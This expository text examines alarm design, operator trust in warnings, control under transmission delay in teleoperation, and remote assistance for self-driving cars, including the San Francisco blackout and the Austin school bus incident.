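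*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) describes the experiment that suggested the distinction. Students sorted visual signals with the help of a warning indicator, in a task that resembled control of a production plant. Meyer varied how valid the indicator was and how close it was to what they had to judge. The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to the indicator's validity, but even at the end of the experiment they still responded to warnings that carried no valid information. People can evidently trust an alarm too much as well as too little. Wickens and Colcombe put the reliability below which an aid starts to hinder people at roughly 75%. Below that level, some people keep following the aid though they would do better to ignore it.

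Meyer worked out in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) that a rational operator's compliance with an alarm should depend only on the share of alarms that are real, and her reliance on its silence only on the share of silences that are safe. In the base-rate example, 99 alarms in 100 are false but only one silence in about 990,000 coincides with a fault, so the operator should doubt the alarm whenever it sounds but trust its silence almost completely.

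Operators' compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In their experiments, misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. A driver who no longer believes the lamp when it is lit may also start checking the temperature gauge when the lamp is dark, and so lose much of the lamp's benefit. This effect of false alarms is hard to reconcile with the better flying in the cockpit study. False alarms also interrupt other work, and Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that earlier experiments on how the threshold affects a second task gave ambiguous results.

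Reliance on alarms has its own danger, because a broken alarm is also silent. In the North American blackout of 2003, control-room operators did not know that their alarm software had failed. Complacency, the wider habit of leaving things to a machine that has always worked, falls under the supervision of automation.

As one remedy, engineers have proposed an alarm that indicates how likely a conflict is, with amber for possible and red for likely. Wickens and Colcombe tested it and found no overall benefit over a two-state alert. With the higher threshold, pilots responded faster to the three-state alert when the tracking task was easy and more slowly when it was hard. Wickens and Colcombe cite an older experiment that found the opposite pattern, with such an alarm helping most under a heavy load, so its value remains unsettled.

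### False alarms with a visible cause

People seem to respond differently to a false alarm depending on why it was false. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007), Lees and Lee compared two kinds in a driving simulator. A *false alarm*, in their narrower sense, is a random activation that the driver cannot connect with anything on the road. An *unnecessary alarm* responds to a real situation, such as a car slowing down, that the system treats as hazardous but the driver does not. Random alarms lowered drivers' trust and later compliance, while unnecessary alarms fostered both, presumably because they showed drivers that the system was detecting real events on the road.

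*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined records of 495 conflict alerts at American control centres, 45% of them false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that drew no response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or reacting to them late. Controllers had often turned an aircraft before the alert sounded. They could see on radar whether two tracks would meet, so checking a false alert took little more than a glance. The study doesn't show that a 45% false-alert rate would be harmless where operators have no evidence besides the alarm.

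On a hospital ward, a nurse is usually with another patient when a monitor sounds. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) recorded 551 hours of care by 38 nurses for 100 children. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, and 50 of them, about one in 235, called for any action. After statistical adjustment, the median response time was 10.4 minutes.

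The details make that figure less alarming. The median response time was 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, so the nurses were sorting alarms by type, not ignoring them all. They also came sooner to children who had already had an alarm that needed treatment (5.5 minutes against 10.7), much as one would expect if they were tracking how often alarms were real. But response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift. This resembles Mackworth's decrement, although nurses may simply have more to do late in a shift.

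### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. It then stuck open instead of closing when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the lamp for this valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was still open.

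The control loop had no return path. The lamp showed operators the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position. A lamp wired to the valve itself would have closed the loop, and after the accident American regulators required a direct indication of valve position.

The emergency pumps had started automatically and were pushing in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned in training to keep a set water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the system, and to fear filling it completely. With the valve open, that level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators were in a closed loop, but they were controlling the pressuriser level instead of the amount of water in the reactor, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators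 had left the pumps alone.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Craig Faust, an operator, later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it wasn't giving them any useful information.

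Long before that morning, too many alarms had made the panel less useful. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A lamp that stays lit in normal operation cannot alert operators to a fault, and it makes new alarms harder to notice. The firm that designed the plant recognised the danger of too many alarms during design but never resolved it.

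The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at 9% of full power, and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

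### Milford Haven

Fifteen years later, on 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and the operators tried for hours to keep it running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, flammable liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, where the refinery burns off waste gas, and escaped through a broken pipe.

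As at Three Mile Island, the display showed the wrong state for a valve, and a flood of alarms hid evidence that might have exposed the mistake. The regulator found that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective and that the screens gave no overview of the process. An overview matters for the same reason as the controllers' radar picture. It lets an operator see that more liquid is entering a vessel than leaving it, without having to work this out from individual alarms.

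The regulator also blamed poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the decision to keep running the unit when it should have been shut down. Better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators a better chance to recognise that they should stop.

### What the standards ask for

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' lessons sheet on the accident, *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94*, recommends that engineers write down the response each alarm requires from the operator and limit the number of alarms to what one person can effectively monitor. Both rules are central to the guidance that industry now uses. EEMUA 191, which a British association of plant operators and equipment users first published in 1999, covers the design and management of alarm systems. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, covers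 the whole life of an alarm, from the decision to create it through to its review and removal.

ISA-18.2 reserves the word *alarm* for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. The system may log a message that requires no response, but it should not sound an alarm for it. The main task is *rationalisation*, in which a team reviews the alarms one at a time and records each one's cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. If team members cannot name a response, they remove the alarm. Few of the 52 permanently lit alarms at Three Mile Island could have passed this test.

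EEMUA 191 rates an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a serious upset, an operator should be able to manage fewer than ten alarms, but more than 100 will probably make her abandon the alarm system. These limits address a problem that signal detection theory, in its simple form, leaves out because it treats each alarm separately. When many alarms arrive together, even the true ones compete for the operator's time.

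There is less evidence that the standards work than their wide adoption suggests. The limits they set are based more on surveys of control rooms and professional judgement than on controlled trials. Companies can easily show that the number of alarms fell after a review, but this doesn't prove that the review helped, since a team can also delete alarms that operators need. Serious accidents are so rare at any one plant that comparing accident rates would take decades.

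Hospitals offer a somewhat better test of the principle because emergencies are more common there. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial on a heart ward in Boston. Staff turned off the sound for alarms that nurses had been ignoring, and set the rest so that a nurse had to come and deal with them. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the hospital recorded no harm from a missed event. The trial lasted only weeks and compared one ward with its own past. That is enough to show that most of the noise was unnecessary, but not that patients are as safe as before in the rarest emergencies.

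The most damaging signal at Three Mile Island was a single lamp, which counting alarms would not have exposed. A plant can meet every limit in EEMUA 191 and still have an indicator that shows only that a command was sent but appears to confirm that it was carried out. To find such an indicator, an engineer has to trace each signal back to its sensor and check what that sensor measures.

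## Steering a distant machine through a delay

Even an accurate signal shows a machine's past state. This lag seldom matters in a control room, but someone steering a distant machine sees where it was a moment ago, and it keeps moving while her command travels to it.

When someone drives a car from an office, a camera on the car captures a frame and a computer compresses it. A mobile network and then cables carry the frame to the office, where another computer unpacks it and a screen displays it. The operator sees that the car is drifting and turns a wheel on her desk. A sensor reads the wheel's angle, the link carries the reading back, and a motor in the car turns the front wheels. She sees the result in later frames.

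Every step adds delay. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves up to 33 milliseconds between an event and the next picture, and a screen that refreshes 60 times a second can add another 17. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so it could cross the United States in only about 20 milliseconds. The delay is often different in each direction, because a video picture contains far more data than a steering angle. Motional, an American developer of self-driving cars, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from its vehicles to the people who advise them and 80 milliseconds in the other direction, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

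The operator adds her own delay. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a typical pilot delay of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, far less than the 1.14 seconds that drivers needed at an amber light. A pilot holding a course already has her hands on the controls and corrects constantly. An operator reacting that fast over a link like Motional's would complete the loop in roughly half a second or a little more, not counting the time the steering motor and the car need to respond.

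### Why late corrections cause weaving

Duane McRuer's finding that people adapt to whatever they control led to a compact description of the whole loop, the *crossover model*. Whatever the machine is like, a practised operator adjusts until she and the machine together behave roughly as follows:

speed of correction = ω<sub>c</sub> × (error τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the total delay around the loop, including the operator's own. The *crossover frequency* ω<sub>c</sub> measures how vigorously she corrects, in radians per second (one full cycle is 2π, or about 6.3, radians). The loop removes most of any disturbance that cycles much more slowly than this and does little about faster ones, so a high crossover frequency means tight control.

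Suppose the car is swinging gently from one side of its lane to the other. If a correction lags by half a swing, the one meant for a car too far left arrives when the car is too far right, and pushes it further right. The loop is stable only if its gain has dropped below 1 at the frequency where the lag reaches half a swing. In the crossover model a quarter of a swing is lost from the start, because a correction sets how fast the car moves back and its position takes time to follow. That leaves a quarter, or π/2 radians, for the delay. At the crossover frequency the delay uses up ω<sub>c</sub> × τ radians, so the condition is

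ω<sub>c</sub> × τ < π/2

A total delay of 0.25 seconds allows a crossover frequency of up to about 6.3 radians per second, and 0.75 seconds allows only about 2.1. At the limit, the car weaves with a period of four times the delay, or one second in the first case and three in the second. A sensible operator stays well below the limit, because near it the car swings many times before each disturbance dies away.

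Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, simulated a person tracking a moving target, using published values of 4.3 radians per second for the crossover frequency and 0.14 seconds for the delay. The product of the two is 0.6, below the limit of 1.57. If a link to the machine adds a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, the product rises to 1.9, and the same corrections make each swing wider than the last. To bring the product back to 0.6, the person has to lower her crossover frequency to about 1.4 radians per second, a third of what it was.

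A driver can't make up for a delay by trying harder. When a gust pushes the car to the left, she has to correct gently and accept that the car will stay off line for longer. If she turns the wheel further because nothing seems to be happening, the car begins to weave. She can also slow down, so that the same steering error carries the car sideways more slowly.

The model leaves out a driver's ability to see a bend coming and turn early to allow for the delay. But turning the steering wheel first changes where the car is pointing and only then its position in the lane, and this extra step leaves less room for delay than the formula suggests.

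### Move and wait

When the delay is long, people stop steering continuously. William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, studied operators of a simple remote arm that could move in two directions and grip. He reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) that most of them adopted a "move and wait" strategy of their own accord. The operator makes a move without feedback, stops until the picture shows its effect, and then makes the next. Waiting keeps corrections from piling up, and she will reach the target with any delay as long as each move brings the arm closer.

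The price is time, and Ferrell could predict it accurately from trials without a delay. In simplified form,

T ≈ T<sub>0</sub> + N × (t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>r</sub>)

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the time the task takes without delay, *N* the number of waits, *t*<sub>d</sub> the round-trip delay and *t*<sub>r</sub> the operator's reaction time. With a delay of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2, a ten-second task that needs five waits takes 28.5 seconds.

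*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a thesis that Sheridan supervised, extended the result to an arm that could place objects at any position and angle. Black ran one tape at 7.5 inches a second through two video recorders, 26.25 inches apart along the tape, so the second played the picture 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay did the most harm where the task needed the most precision, and final positioning took up a larger share of the total time.

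Even a short delay can change how people operate a machine. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983), four people guided a simulated probe into holes in a board. They switched from continuous control to a move-and-wait strategy at delays of 0.25 seconds or longer. That was the shortest delay tested, so the change may begin at even shorter ones. Task time rose linearly with the delay, while alignment accuracy stayed the same. Pennington had told the subjects that accuracy mattered more than time, which gave them good reason to wait.

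Operators can deal with a delay by pausing after each move to see its result, but only if the task allows pauses. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, people had to guide a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials they began to move and pause, so the experimenters imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent it. In remote driving, traffic sets the pace, and a driver at 50 km/h cannot wait to see the result of each move before making the next unless she stops the car every time.

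### Closing the loop at the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 as a way around the delay. A computer at the far end controls the machine, so the fast control loop no longer passes through the link, and the delay affects only how soon the operator learns the outcome. Sheridan later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a review of research needs for space, that the arrangement had advantages even without a transmission delay. A machine that is about to drop or hit something must react faster than a distant person can.

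Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so operators have to give a rover the goal of a movement and let it carry out the movement. If someone tried to steer it continuously with a total delay of ten minutes, then at the limit of stability the rover would weave from one side to the other and back every 40 minutes.

The drawback is that the remote machine must handle everything the operator's goal leaves unspecified. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes a method in which operators test a task on a simulated robot before sending it to the real one. The method assumes that the robot's sensors capture enough of its surroundings for it to finish the task without help. If they don't, the operator may learn of the failure only after the robot has acted.

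Under *shared control*, the person and the machine divide the work more finely. In one proposal for heart surgery, the robot adds the heart's measured motion to the surgeon's movements, so that she can work as if the heart were still. *Man-Machine Interface Issues in Space Telerobotics* describes a system built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which the operator moves a robot arm by hand in some directions while a computer uses sensors near the gripper to control its movement in the others. A remotely driven car could divide the work the same way, keeping its lane and braking for obstacles while the operator chooses the route.

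### Touch that arrives late

In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built manipulator arms for handling radioactive material behind shielding. His first arms ran on electric switches and were slow and awkward because the operator could not feel what they touched. He then connected the operator's arm to the working arm with gears and cables, which carried forces and vibrations back to the operator's hand. This mechanical linkage limited how far apart the two arms could be, and he later coupled them electrically.

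In electrical *force feedback*, a sensor measures the force at the remote arm and a motor pushes back on the operator's hand. If the arm hits a steel wall and the force signal is delayed, the operator has already driven the arm harder against the wall by the time she feels it. The large force then throws her hand back and the arm leaves the wall, but for a moment she still feels the push. As the push fades, her hand moves forward and the arm strikes the wall again. A hard wall makes this worse because a small movement against it produces a large force (a high gain).

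Moving and then waiting doesn't solve the problem of delayed force feedback, because the force moves the operator's hand whether or not she decides to act. Sheridan concluded that continuous force feedback to the hand on the control fails under delay, both in theory and in experiments. He suggested sending back only brief pulses from unexpected contacts, and reducing the machine's response to the operator's movements during each pulse. Other designers turn the force into a sound or a vibration, which informs the operator without pushing her hand.

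The length of the delay often determines what an operator can do. From 2004, German engineers could feel contacts made by a robot arm on the International Space Station, because a direct radio link kept the delay to about 20 milliseconds. They had left out force feedback in their 1993 experiment on the Space Shuttle, when signals took six to seven seconds to make the round trip. A surgeon in New York who removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001 also had no force feedback and worked by sight alone.

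One family of remedies tracks energy. A device is *passive* if it can't give out more energy than it has received or stored, like a spring or a shock absorber. Any combination of passive parts is also passive, and people seem to handle such devices without instability, so engineers don't need to know in advance how hard the wall is. A delayed link isn't passive, because the power entering one end no longer matches the power leaving the other, and the surplus can drive the bouncing.

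*Wave variables* make the link passive again. Instead of sending the velocity *v* and the force *F* as they are, each end sends a mixture of the two:

outgoing: u = (bv + F)/√(2b)

returning: w = (bv − F)/√(2b)

The power through the link, *Fv*, then equals *u*²/2 − *w*²/2. Each signal carries its own share of the energy, like a wave along a rope. A delay adds no energy to either signal, so the link remains passive however long the delay is.

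This degrades what the operator feels. A high value of *b* gives her strong contact forces but makes the control heavy to move, while a low value makes the control light but weakens the contact forces. A simpler method adds damping at both ends, and the damping must exceed the stiffness of the coupling multiplied by the average of the two one-way delays. If the delay doubles, the designer has to either double the damping, which makes the control sluggish, or halve the stiffness, which makes steel feel more like rubber. Newer methods avoid much of this sluggishness by tracking the energy and intervening only when the system would release more than it has taken in, but like the others, they don't let the operator feel the wall any sooner.

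### Showing the operator the present

A *predictive display* shows the operator an estimate of the machine's current state. A computer applies each command immediately to a model of the machine and draws the result, perhaps as a stick figure, over the delayed video. The operator can see where the machine should be and make several moves before stopping to check, so she waits less often. Sheridan and a colleague tested such a display with a remote arm in 1984. In the 1993 Shuttle experiment, operators on the ground worked with a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, which engineers corrected with data from the real robot. Even a very simple aid can help, such as the small arrow on the screen that told Pennington's subjects immediately when the computer had received a command. They found it most useful when the delays were long.

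The prediction is only as accurate as the model. A computer can predict where the operator's own machine will be because it has her commands, but it has no such information about other moving objects. Sheridan proposed that the operator mark another vehicle on successive frames so that the computer could extrapolate its path. That might work for a satellite, but a pedestrian can turn round within the delay, and one who has just stepped out from behind a van appears in neither the model nor the delayed picture.

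### Remote driving

*Remote driving* is teleoperation in which a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so if the picture is 300 milliseconds old, the car is 4.2 metres further on than the operator sees. When she brakes, the car travels further while she reacts and her command reaches it. A reaction time of 1.14 seconds, the figure measured for amber lights, adds nearly 16 metres. Delay therefore increases stopping distance moderately, and a driver can allow for it by going more slowly. Delay in steering is harder to manage because it can make the control loop unstable.

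Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that they already drove worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the study but makes a stronger claim, that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. That may well be true, but we can't predict how many crashes to expect from worse driving in a simulator. The delay that is acceptable also depends on speed. At 10 mph, the fastest Tesla lets its remote staff drive, a car moves only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

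A German ordinance has permitted remote driving on public roads in approved areas since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial. In Las Vegas, the Berlin company Vay began a commercial service in 2024 in which a remote driver delivers a rental car and the customer then drives it. The car is empty while the remote driver controls it, so the risk of a late correction falls on other road users.

### What delay means for remote assistance

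Most companies that run self-driving cars say they do not drive them remotely. Their staff provide *remote assistance*, answering questions or giving advice while the car continues to drive itself. In 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how long information takes to travel between a vehicle and these assistants.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
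| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given |

Tesla gave no figure for its latency. That latency matters most because Tesla is the only company in the senator's report whose remote staff may drive the car.

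Worst cases also matter more than averages when a person is steering. A remote driver with a link like May Mobility's, at 120 milliseconds each way, and her own delay of 0.2 seconds would face a total delay of 0.44 seconds. Multiplying that by a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second gives 0.88, well within the limit. If the latency then jumps to 500 milliseconds each way, the product rises to 2.4, above the limit. Corrections that were safe a moment earlier now make the car weave, and she has to notice the change before she can adapt.

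A long delay makes a remote assistant's information out of date, but it doesn't destabilise the steering, because the car controls that itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's latency to the blink of an eye. Its latency figures are medians, so half of all transmissions take longer. But if an assistant abroad spends five seconds studying a blocked street, the picture she used is 5.5 seconds old when her answer arrives, and the link accounts for only half a second of that. Using an assistant in the United States would shorten the total by 0.2 seconds.

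Waymo argues that network equipment affects latency more than distance does, but the senator's office cites the higher latency abroad as evidence against this. Some of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, about 12,000 kilometres from the western United States. Light needs at least 60 milliseconds to travel that far in a cable, so distance explains over half of the extra 100 milliseconds of latency abroad. But distance can't be the main cause of the 150 milliseconds within the United States, because a cable across the whole country adds about 20 milliseconds.

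No federal standard sets a maximum latency for remote assistance, and the senator's office found no research that identifies a dangerous one. A single limit would be of limited use because a car stopped at a blocked junction can wait several seconds for an answer, while a car that needs advice to avoid a collision could not rely on any mobile link. Companies say that their cars check an answer against what their own sensors detect at that moment and reject it if it is unsafe. Several also say that a car will usually pull over if it cannot reach an assistant in time. These safeguards matter more than a tenth of a second of delay, because they also protect against an answer that was already wrong when the assistant gave it.

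## Machines that stop and ask a person

A warning lamp gives a driver a measurement, and she decides what to do with the car. Remote assistance for a self-driving car reverses these roles. When the car lacks a measurement, it requests one from a distant person, who acts as a sensor, and the software then selects the car's action. The person sees only the situations that the car sends her, and she answers questions that the software has already worded.

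This spares her from watching for a rare event, a task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly. But the request depends on the car's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the software misreads a scene and rates its reading as certain, it sends no request. Engineers who choose how much uncertainty triggers a request face the same trade-off as when setting a warning lamp's threshold, except that a needless request can also hold up traffic.

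### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a typical request. A robotaxi comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends that question to the company's remote assistants. An assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras next to a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened a moment earlier. The car combines the assistant's answer with its own readings and picks a path.

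In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a whole path. Waymo shows a narrow street where a truck and a robotaxi cannot pass each other. The car would normally stay out of private driveways, but the agent guides it into one to make room for the truck.

Other companies described similar arrangements in their replies to Senator Markey. Aurora's self-driving trucks may request help at an unusual road closure, and they pull off the freeway if nobody answers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which a human agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the company has not cleared in advance.

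In its own letter to the senator, Waymo added that the system passes each request only to an available agent certified for that type of question. It said that advice arrives within seconds on average, and that the car resolves most of its questions itself before anyone answers. The agent then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city. She gets no immediate feedback and may never find out whether her answer was right, though Waymo can learn from mistakes because it logs and audits the exchanges.

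### Advice the car can reject

Waymo uses a video to illustrate that its cars can reject advice. An agent proposes a path, but the car waits because its sensors have detected a cyclist about to cross that path. The car moves once the road is clear.

The check works there because the car has evidence of its own. It has much less when it asks a question precisely because its sensors cannot settle the matter. Suppose the software puts the chance that a school bus has its red lights flashing at 60%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. If the agent answers "no", the chance falls to

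(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer. But any car that gives its agents' answers enough weight to be useful will sometimes make a mistake because an agent was wrong. The car's ability to reject advice is a good safeguard when an agent suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, but a poor one when the agent gets a fact wrong.

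Whether 1.5% is low enough depends on how bad the mistake would be. If passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then under the rule for warning lamps the car should stay where it is unless the chance of that mistake is below about 1 in 1,000. One "no" is therefore not enough to justify moving. A second "no" from another agent would lower the chance to about 1 in 6,500 if the two agents' errors were independent. That is doubtful if both looked at the same blurred picture.

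### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the *fan-out*. They estimate it from the *neglect time*, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and the *interaction time* that a person then needs to set it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one operator can handle six robots, helping the other five while the first works alone.

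This assumes that the robots need help neatly one after another. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied people in charge of several drones, corrected the formula for waiting. A machine may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one, has not noticed the problem, or is still working out what is going on. In simplified form,

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

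With three minutes of waiting, the same operator can handle three robots instead of six. A remote assistant receives the request automatically and is unlikely to overlook it, but she has not been following the car, so she has to work out the scene from scratch.

When agents work as a pool, the average number of busy agents equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time. It has not published how often its cars request help, but suppose every car is on the road, requests help once an hour and needs 30 seconds of an agent's time. The fleet would then send 50 requests a minute and keep 25 agents busy on average. The fan-out formula gives the same result, since 59.5 minutes divided by half a minute, plus one, is 120 cars per agent, or 25 agents for 3,000 cars.

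If the cars ask independently of each other, the number of busy agents varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5. All 70 agents would be busy only if that number rose by nine standard deviations, which will practically never happen by chance. A manager who looked at ordinary days would conclude that the company had nearly three times the staff it needed.

### When many cars ask for the same reason

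Suppose the power fails in part of a city, and 800 of the cars each begin sending a request every four minutes. Together they send 200 requests a minute, and the other 2,200 cars send about 37. Answering every request would take about 118 agents. The 70 on duty can answer 140 requests a minute, so the queue grows by about 97 a minute.

The queue cannot grow at that rate for long, because a car that is already waiting does not send a second request. If the agents take requests in order, the queue levels off once each request waits about 3.6 minutes. At that point, about 380 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment. A car in another city that requests help with cones waits just as long.

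Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car needs help with a situation, all the others that meet it probably will too. Many copies of one AI agent could similarly send more requests at once than the people who approve its actions can handle. The average load is therefore a poor basis for staffing. The company needs to know how many machines could need help at the same time for the same reason, and what they will do while they wait.

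### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the software also asks a human agent to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

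Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

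The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) was almost certainly counting stops, about two for each car, when it wrote after a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 pm, and there were 1,593 *stoppage events*. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The number of retrievals also fits a count of stops. Waymo wrote that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself and that people retrieved the rest, which leaves at most 63 retrievals and is consistent with the city's count of at least 63.

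Waymo objects that many of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that a car may sometimes have been able to proceed without the help it received. Both points are reasonable. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one of them, over three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The illustrative fleet above would have produced more than 6,000 long stops in one hour. The real surge must have been much smaller, but it was enough to halt the service.

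At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the hearing that the surge that held up the cars had also slowed the hotline first responders use to get a car moved. City officials complained that in one case the company took almost an hour to respond.

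Smith, a legal scholar, observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis also blocked each other. Agents can clear such a jam only by freeing the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Smith suspects that badly managed queues can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would. He was partly speculating, but Waymo later explained that a backlog had formed, which fits his suspicion better than his other guesses, that the mobile network had failed or that the cars had rejected all advice.

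Smith also questions how the industry classifies such cars. Waymo calls its system level 4, which means the car can bring itself to a safe stop without a person. A level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label if the car pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, and waits for someone to answer. The companies promise that a car will pull over if it loses its connection, but this did not help in San Francisco because the connection apparently held and nobody was free to answer.

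Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. That one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake in it affects every car in the region. Marking a region this way works only for power cuts. A flood or an evacuation would raise different questions, and Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants whatever the cause.

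### The Austin school bus

Three weeks later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next.

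Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same. In all, the robotaxi and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

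Until it received an answer, the car in Austin had acted correctly by stopping and asking the question that mattered. If nobody had replied, it might well have waited until the bus moved off, and waiting would have prevented the violation. In San Francisco, however, waiting for an answer caused the harm. Engineers therefore have to set the default for a missing or doubtful answer separately for each type of question, because no single rule suits both cases.

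The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent in the Austin case held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. The concern about licences arises because Waymo, the only company in the inquiry that employs agents abroad, has about half of its agents in the Philippines, working with local licences. This agent was in Michigan, where the overseas policy does not apply, so a missing American licence is an unlikely explanation. The ordinary delay of a fraction of a second also explains little, because the car was standing still and the stop arms stayed out. A frozen or badly delayed picture, automation bias or haste could still explain why the agent answered "no", but the NTSB has not given a reason.

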